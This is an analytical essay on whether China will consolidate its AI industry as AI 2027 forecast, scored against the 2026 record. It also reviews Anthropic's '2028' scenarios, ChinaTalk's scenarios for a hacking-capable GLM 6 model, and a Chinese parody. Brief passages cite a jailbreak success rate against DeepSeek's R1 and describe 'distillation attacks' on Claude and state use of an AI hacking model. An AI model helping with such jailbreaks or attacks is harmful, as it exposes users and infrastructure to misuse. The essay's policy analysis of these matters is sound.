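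Chinese companies already share a good deal publicly. DeepSeek built several of its smaller reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Fortune China says Meta used Qwen in training its Muse Spark model. The information-sharing system in AI 2027 would have to cover what companies now keep to themselves, such as training data and failed experiments.

### Who holds the chips

No public source shows how many AI chips each Chinese company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* groups all Chinese buyers into one category, which held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Data-centre capacity is the best available substitute for chip counts. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts.

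| Company | Expected capacity at the end of 2026 | Share of 24 gigawatts | How it gets the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 gigawatts | 22% | Leases almost all of it |
| Alibaba | 3.9 gigawatts | 16% | Leases more than it builds |
| Tencent | 2.4 gigawatts | 10% | Leases and builds similar amounts |
| Baidu | 1.1 gigawatts | 5% | Leases more than it builds |
| Huawei | 1.0 gigawatts | 4% | Builds almost all of it |

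These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that to control half of the total, a national project would need about as much capacity as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have combined.

The companies also buy their own chips. In June 2026 ByteDance was negotiating with Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai chipmaker that expected to ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips that year, according to The Standard's *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips*. Iluvatar would be ByteDance's third major Chinese supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance was also considering chips from Baidu, a direct competitor that already sold chips to Tencent. Most of the Iluvatar chips were for answering users' questions, not for training models.

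Local governments also add their own sites. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing for AI talent and investment. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city of Beijing alone planned to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in the second half of 2026. At about one petaflop per H100, that equals roughly 50,000 H100s, or 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

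Yu calls this arrangement "managed pluralism" and quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans electricity, data centres and education, and companies compete to use them. Yu's description fits the record of 2025 and 2026 much better than nationalisation does.

### What the state directs

The state's control over researchers has tightened the most. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. In September it told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій.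 Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg.

A government planning to move researchers to a secret site would want travel limits first, but so would one that simply feared losing them. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, found the limits unsurprising, since American companies offer some people tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, estimates that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. The limits keep researchers in China but leave them at the companies where they already worked.

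Beijing has also tightened control over where technology goes. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese regulators made Meta reverse the deal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to begin registering such exports immediately, while the rules were still a draft. Earlier revisions of the export list had not required this.

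DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration within six days, which allowed them to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing can clearly impose a rule on the whole industry quickly, but it used that power to register the release of model weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the draft offers open-source exports simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. A government gathering its best models into a secret national project would be unlikely to do this.

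China's internet regulator also isn't treating the leading companies as partners in a national project. InternetUA cites a report that the regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges.

Pressure to buy domestic chips constrains the AI companies and supports the chipmakers. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to "heed Beijing's call". *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers held more than half of the domestic AI chip market by July, although Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models. In the short run, this policy probably makes pooling harder because it spreads purchases over many chip designs with different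 software, and AI 2027 describes mixed chips as a serious problem for DeepCent.

Chinese state money mostly goes to many separate companies. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang describes new national AI funds and hundreds of billions of yuan committed to AI ventures, with priority given to young companies. A government that wanted a single national laboratory would have little reason to fund so many new competitors.

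The plans for national computing networks come closest to pooling. Since 2022, a programme called East Data, West Computing has placed data centres in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. In July 2026, officials presented a plan to connect the country's computing resources in a single grid, which China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes as a project lasting decades. The grid would pool chips the way a power grid pools power stations, to serve many customers. In an emergency, its operators might be able to give one project priority, but a large training run works best with its chips close together, and these data centres are far apart.

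The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supports several large clusters run by different companies. In September it called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips. The same week, JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads announced a 100,000-chip cluster, which they plan to open to companies across industries (Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*).

China has announced no body to combine its companies' AI research, as far as is publicly known. The most prominent new organisation of 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is an international body concerned with AI rules and development, not with merging laboratories. Xi announced it in July, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China might not need a new body to pool research, since the Party's Central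 Science and Technology Commission, which has existed since 2023, could presumably do it.

### Bombs, chips and solar panels

China has previously run the kind of programme that AI 2027 describes. Mao Zedong's government decided in January 1955 to develop nuclear weapons, moved scientists to a secret site in Qinghai and kept their work hidden even from their relatives. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Officials call this way of concentrating resources on one goal the "whole-nation system", and Xi has revived the phrase for chips and other strategic technologies.

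China's first nuclear test came almost ten years after the decision to start the programme, but less than two years after the Party put a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of it in November 1962. So China can organise a national project quickly once its leaders give it their full attention and much of the groundwork exists. Merging AI companies would be harder in one respect, because the nuclear scientists already worked for the state, and nobody had to persuade shareholders or keep customers supplied while the scientists moved to Qinghai.

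The record in semiconductors is more recent and less impressive. A national chip fund set up in 2014 helped finance SMIC, which now makes Huawei's AI chips. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of that fund and several other managers. In Wuhan, a company called Hongxin planned a 128 billion yuan chip factory and collapsed without producing any chips. Local governments often support such projects to win a share of a national priority, which causes the duplication that Xi complained about in 2025. The results suggest that Beijing can direct a lot of money at a technology without being able to control what local officials do with it.

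Wang sees some of this waste as part of the method. She notes that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies had closed or given up their registration in two years, which many Chinese investors take as evidence of a bubble. That number must include companies only slightly connected to AI, since Xinhua counts about 6,200 AI enterprises nationwide. Wang compares the industry to solar panels and electric cars, which the state also treated as priorities and built up with its capital. Chinese AI in 2026 looks much more like those industries than like the nuclear programme.

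None of this proves that Beijing would choose the same method for AGI. If its leaders came to see AI as a weapon, the nuclear precedent would become much more relevant. The chip fund's problems would then be an argument for central control, because a single guarded site would prevent thirty provinces from building their own sites.

### Why a merger would be slow, and what a crisis could change

Rival companies have little reason to cooperate unless the state forces them. Qian notes that Chinese companies have "low incentives to exchange data with each other" and that platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders. She is responding to the claim that China's data gives it an advantage, but the same reluctance would also affect a merger. If the state ordered companies to share data, they might hand over a large quantity but withhold the parts that give each company its advantage.

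A forced merger might also drive away the people it needs. The Straits Times warns that even the travel limits could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Compulsory relocation would be a much stronger reason to leave. China already has trouble attracting people back. Qian cites research that found that 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at such institutions in 2025.

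A merger could also end useful competition. If DeepSeek and Alibaba try different methods, one can succeed where the other fails, while a single laboratory might commit most of its chips to the wrong one. Guo and Xu's argument that innovation needs open competition applies here too. This objection would weaken once everyone agreed on what to build, because the main task would then be building it at the largest possible scale. In AI 2027, China has the methods and later a model it stole from OpenBrain, so it has less need to try different approaches than a country exploring on its own.

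China also needs its chips to run AI services. According to Fortune China, the country was processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in early 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. AI 2027 leaves about half of China's compute outside the collective at first, which would keep many services running. Companies would still lose capacity they had promised to customers, and officials who want AI throughout the economy would have to accept slower adoption.

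A crisis could change these priorities. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no immediate sign of a policy change but thought a major AI accident or national security threat might lead Beijing to restrict open-weight development quickly. They mention the campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020. In its harshest episode, in July 2021, the government ordered for-profit companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, and several listed in New York lost most of their market value. Private ownership would probably not stop Beijing from taking over an AI company.

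But these examples mostly show Beijing stopping things. It can ban a release or take a passport in a day. To run a joint laboratory, it would have to choose a leader, agree on common software and decide whose projects to cancel, and teams that had recently been rivals would have to do much of that work. A serious crisis could probably lead Beijing to compel information sharing and prioritize one project within months. Merging most leading researchers into a productive team within a year seems possible but optimistic, especially without an obvious lead company like DeepCent.

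### Scoring the mid-2026 forecast

| What AI 2027 expects by mid-2026 | The record to late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China's leader commits fully and begins nationalisation | Founders and private investors still control the leading start-ups | No public sign, but a secret decision can't be ruled out |
| AI companies immediately begin sharing information | Companies publish openly and report exports to a ministry | No known system, though a secret one could exist |
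| Researchers start merging into one collective, over about a year | New companies are entering the field | No sign so far; the deadline is mid-2027 |
| The state creates a secured zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No known public report of one | Probably did not happen |
| The zone has power for the world's largest cluster | No known zone | Can't be scored separately |
| Almost half of China's compute works for the collective | Several companies and local governments run their own data centres | Almost certainly did not happen, though outsiders can't see how each chip is used |
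| More than 80% of new chips go to the zone | Companies buy chips for their own sites | Did not happen |
| Researchers move to the zone at a later date | Travel limits, but no known relocation | Not yet due |

The forecast about new chips fails most clearly. If one site were taking more than 80% of China's new supply, ByteDance, JD Cloud and the city of Beijing could hardly all be planning large additions. The leadership could keep a decision secret, but diverting most of the country's chips would affect too many companies to stay hidden for long.

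China's released models are further evidence against a large pool of compute. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese models released by 20 October 2026 had used at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training. Half of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do that in about ten hours if they ran as efficiently as in a normal large training run. Chips of mixed types at many sites would be much slower, but even at a tenth of the speed they would need only about four days. Chinese companies have therefore released nothing that would need a national effort to train. This evidence doesn't rule out a collective training a much larger model in secret.

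Beijing also can't simply reassign all of this compute, because more than a third of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is in data centres abroad. To have half of the total without those chips, the collective would need almost four-fifths of the chips inside China. If AI 2027 counts only chips inside China, the collective would need half of them.

Agreements and intentions make up most of what outsiders can't see. ChinaTalk points out that even the American government doesn't have enough information to know how Chinese companies use the compute they rent. Two laboratories could exchange research notes on official orders without changing their ownership or buying any chips. Pooling in AI 2027 begins with this kind of exchange, so the lack of public evidence counts less against the first stage than against the later ones.

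Slower AI progress than AI 2027 predicted could partly explain why the consolidation it describes hasn't happened yet. At 65% of the predicted pace, the markers in the table would be expected in early 2027 or later, and the merger would finish around August 2028. But the delay can't explain why the industry has moved in the opposite direction since AI 2027 came out, with more companies, more private shareholders and more buyers for Chinese chips.

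## Two scenarios from 2026

In both futures in Anthropic's *2028*, Chinese companies follow the American leaders in much the same way, and how close they get depends on what the US government does. Neither future requires China to merge its AI companies or steal a model's weights. *China's Mythos Moment* begins after a Chinese company has caught up, at least in hacking, and examines what the Chinese government would do with the model.

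### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic released its paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's trip to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* said the timing was no coincidence. Anthropic expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and thinks 2026 may be the year America could secure a lasting lead.

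In the first scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic wants democracies to use that time to fix vulnerable software and set rules for AI. Chinese AI companies find few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington can press Beijing for concessions on AI and trade.

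In the second future, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China still comes out ahead in some respects because its companies, ministries and armed forces adopt AI faster. Its hackers get further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world on older chips, offering second-tier but cheap models.

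Anthropic's introduction makes this future sound worse than the scenario does by suggesting that Chinese companies might overtake America, which never happens in the scenario. A gap of a few months is also close to the eight months that CAISI measured between released models in 2026. The second future therefore roughly continues the present, while the first would require the American lead to grow by at least half in two years.

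Anthropic expects compute to produce that growth, partly because researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation makes the range plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, up from the five to seven times that current counts suggest. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the research Egan cites, that increase would add five to nine months to the American lead. Adding this to CAISI's estimate of eight months gives a lead of 13 to 17 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation would add about six and a half more. So the chip controls alone might be enough for a one-year lead, but a two-year lead would need nearly everything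 to work.

Anthropic asks for three policies:

1. Stop chip smuggling, limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chip-making equipment.
2. Make clear in law that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and help American companies share information about them.
3. Promote exports of American AI.

The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill on remote access to chips, but the Senate hadn't passed it when the paper came out.

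The second future also depends on Beijing allowing imports of American chips, a decision Anthropic doesn't discuss. In that future, China can export its own chips because it uses American ones at home, including some it buys under licence. If Beijing keeps limiting imports of Nvidia's H200, those limits will have some of the same effect as the American export controls.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

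All three policies would help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors, protecting Claude's answers and enlarging its foreign market. They would also cost it little business in China, because it had already barred customers there in September 2025, along with majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony for the company. In early June 2026, Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

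*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the paper a lobbying document. It accuses Anthropic of belittling Chinese companies, using Washington to weaken them, and seeking sales abroad. It cites an analysis that found Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's for the same output, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. A company with such prices has good reason to fear cheaper rivals. But the reply explicitly sets aside the merits of the paper's proposals and doesn't rebut its claims about chips.

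Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese analysts put too much weight on such motives. In her view, Amodei supports export controls because he sincerely believes that democracy is better than authoritarianism and that AI could multiply national power. When she explained this to a Chinese acquaintance who works close to the AI industry, he asked whether there was really nothing else. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers supports her view, since the company gave up sales. Sincerity and commercial interest can coexist, though, and neither is evidence of whether the forecast is right.

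### The specialists' replies

Jeffrey Ding gave the most detailed reply in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with the date. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away. His objection is a little unfair, because the paper says that such AI will have arrived by 2028, and an arrival in 2027 would satisfy both forecasts.

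Ding's objection about the speed of adoption is stronger. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it mainly affected communication, transport and logistics rather than producing dramatic new weapons. He expects AI to require similar reorganisation. Even a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday, for a time, cleaning up after the AI.

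Hacking may be an exception. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An organisation can use a model to search code without building factories or retraining an army. Ding's history is therefore a better guide to the economy and most of the military than to hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming. A reader of his newsletter also complained that he hardly considers that AI might rapidly improve itself, which would make the historical cases less relevant.

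Export controls may encourage China to build its own chip industry. This drawback matters more if Ding is right about the pace and AI takes ten years or more to transform national power. Anthropic anticipates the objection and points out that Beijing was subsidising chips long before the controls began and still can't make enough. That answers the objection well for 2028, but less well for the late 2030s.

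Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America if the two countries' models were about equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. Without faster Chinese adoption, the second future would be much less threatening, because China would have slightly worse models and use them less.

He also finds the choice between an American and an authoritarian AI order too simple. The American company Perplexity already lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so American products can contain Chinese models. He thinks the paper repeats the mistake Americans once made about the internet, when they expected it to spread democracy by itself.

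The objections to the paper's account of distillation are partly about language. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which Ding cites, agrees that America should stop Chinese companies from breaking into its models, but warns that the phrase "distillation attacks" will discredit an ordinary technique that universities and businesses need. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. Xu (2026), who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories before writing *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, denies that China has an advantage in data for building leading models, although Anthropic lists plentiful data among China's strengths. If he is right, Chinese companies have a reason besides their chip shortage to train on Claude's answers.

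### Would a larger lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models too early and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It adds that Chinese safety practice is already weaker. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8% for American models.

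This evidence shows a difference in practice, but it doesn't show that a bigger American lead would reduce that difference. Ding doubts it would, and thinks tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if governments want to use features built into chips to check compliance with an agreement.

Anthropic also expects a large lead to help it engage with Chinese experts on safety, but the mood among those experts is a problem for that plan. In September, Zhang reports, a DeepSeek researcher named Liu Shengyu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Chinese media covered the post sympathetically, and most online comments supported him. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but she thinks the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to see them as motivated only by hostility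 to China. A longer lead might still give Washington more bargaining power, but the people it dealt with would trust it less.

Anthropic doesn't answer these critics directly in its later statements. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and defend one another while denying chips to adversaries. The coalition could gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world, so in principle even China could join.

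In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He still thought that one danger of not building advanced AI was that authoritarian powers would have it. A slowdown makes his argument depend more on the size of the American lead, as Aschenbrenner's case for a pause did.

### ChinaTalk's three paths

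When ChinaTalk published its scenarios in July 2026, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos seemed close. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (Zhipu), had said in June that China would have one before the end of the year. Reuters had reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, while Xi Jinping praised openness and also said AI must stay under human control. In ChinaTalk's scenarios, Beijing has to choose between these aims because of the fictional GLM 6.

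On the first path, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Foreign businesses no longer have to choose between low prices and high performance, so they switch to the model in large numbers. Z.ai's market value approaches $500 billion. Beijing could lead the world in AI use and badly damage the American companies' business. But it loses the hacking advantage it thought it had over everyone except America's National Security Agency, and it fears that Chinese companies will suffer most, since American ones have already used Mythos to strengthen their defences. The Party accepts the damage and lets the release stand. Later models need a licence that covers hacking ability as well as political content.

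The second path resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected partners. Z.ai recognises the danger and proposes to the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, that the model be released in stages. Government ministries and large state companies such as State Grid get it first and look for security flaws in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws in other countries' systems. Beijing gains time to prepare and a temporary advantage in espionage.

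The evaluation delays the release longer than anyone intended, because no official wants to be blamed for releasing a model that someone later uses to attack Chinese infrastructure. Investors lose patience, and Chinese programmers mostly continue to reach the best models through unofficial resellers. Officials approve a wider release when they see the gap with America growing. Even then, Z.ai keeps the weights and sells access to a restricted version, and most Chinese companies wait several more months.

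On the third path, the state keeps the full model for itself. New rules require companies to report major updates and give the government exclusive access for as long as it likes. The public gets a deliberately weakened GLM 6. The Foreign Ministry would prefer a global release for China's reputation, and the industry ministry wants the productivity gains, but the security agencies prevail. They want an exclusive weapon, and they fear that Xinjiang separatists or the banned religious movement Falun Gong could use an open model against the state.

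Beijing hacks weaker targets rather than the United States, which is well defended and might retaliate. By early 2027 it has frightened Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan. The state also persuades other AI companies to give Z.ai much of their compute, which slows their own research.

Four members of ChinaTalk's staff gave their own probabilities.

| Contributor | Open release | Staged release | Secrecy |
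|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan doubts that the best models will stay open, because the benefits to China of publishing them are spread thinly while the security agencies would feel the harm directly. He also thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs by itself. Aqib thinks open release is more likely than Jordan does, partly because Moonshot had just published Kimi K3 without any obvious scrutiny.

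Zhang thinks secrecy is most likely because China has a long history of hidden strategic projects, and a model is easier to hide than a factory. The difficulty would be staffing, since China has few star researchers and they know one another well. She adds that outsiders would probably never find out, so a lack of news could not prove her wrong.

China's draft export rules of October 2026, which favour open-source exports, look more like the licensing at the end of the first path than a lockdown. They are weak evidence of how Beijing would handle GLM 6, because it might treat a much more dangerous model differently.

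### Who decides for China

Anthropic mostly writes about China as a single actor, the Communist Party, which controls the country's AI companies and wants to lead. But in Anthropic's own evidence, Chinese executives say they badly need American chips, while officials and state media say the controls are futile. Anthropic suspects the officials are trying to influence Washington. That may be true, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that some officials also had different goals from the companies.

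In ChinaTalk's version, such disagreements decide what happens. The same model could become a product, a state tool or a secret weapon, depending on which ministry prevails and how early the company warns the government. This version better fits the crowded, competitive industry of 2026, but it also makes prediction harder, as the spread of the contributors' probabilities shows.

Neither ChinaTalk's scenarios nor Anthropic's depend on the theft of model weights. In ChinaTalk's, Z.ai builds GLM 6 itself. Washington accuses Z.ai of distillation on the first path, but the story would work without the accusation.

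Beijing faces the hardest decision in ChinaTalk's scenarios, and it involves a trade-off that Anthropic largely ignores. In Anthropic's second future, China uses AI throughout its economy and gains a formidable force of AI-assisted hackers. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might have to give up some of one to get the other. If it publishes the model, Chinese businesses can use it, but so can foreign defenders and China's enemies. Keeping the model secret gives Beijing a better weapon but delays the model's use in the rest of the economy. A staged release postpones this choice for a few months.

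The third path most resembles AI 2027, since one company receives its rivals' compute and works for the state. But the state intervenes only after Z.ai has succeeded, and it does so for hacking, without deciding to race for AGI.

### A Chinese parody

*The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026) describes a China that does well because it adopts AI slowly. Bob Chen, an economist turned venture capitalist, wrote it as a parody of an American scenario that Citrini Research published two days earlier, on 22 February. In Citrini's scenario, AI causes mass layoffs of office workers by 2028, and consumer demand collapses.

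In Chen's version, American unemployment reaches 10.2% while China is barely affected. Only about 30 million of China's 740 million workers do private-sector office work that AI threatens. Officials still make decisions face to face, in meetings that nobody records, so AI has nothing to read. Standard business software never caught on, so AI has little to replace. AI assistants are also limited because Chinese apps don't share information with one another. Meanwhile, China's model makers export huge amounts of cheap AI output, and America accuses them of supplying "intellectual weapons".

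Chen's story is a joke, and China suffers too little in it for it to work as a forecast. One reader of the translation called it self-congratulatory junk. But the joke rests on the same weakness that Ding describes, Chinese organisations' slowness to adopt digital tools. In Anthropic's second future, by contrast, rapid adoption is China's great strength. Chen's officials struggle to get a meeting onto a computer, and nobody in his story steals a model or decides to race for AGI.
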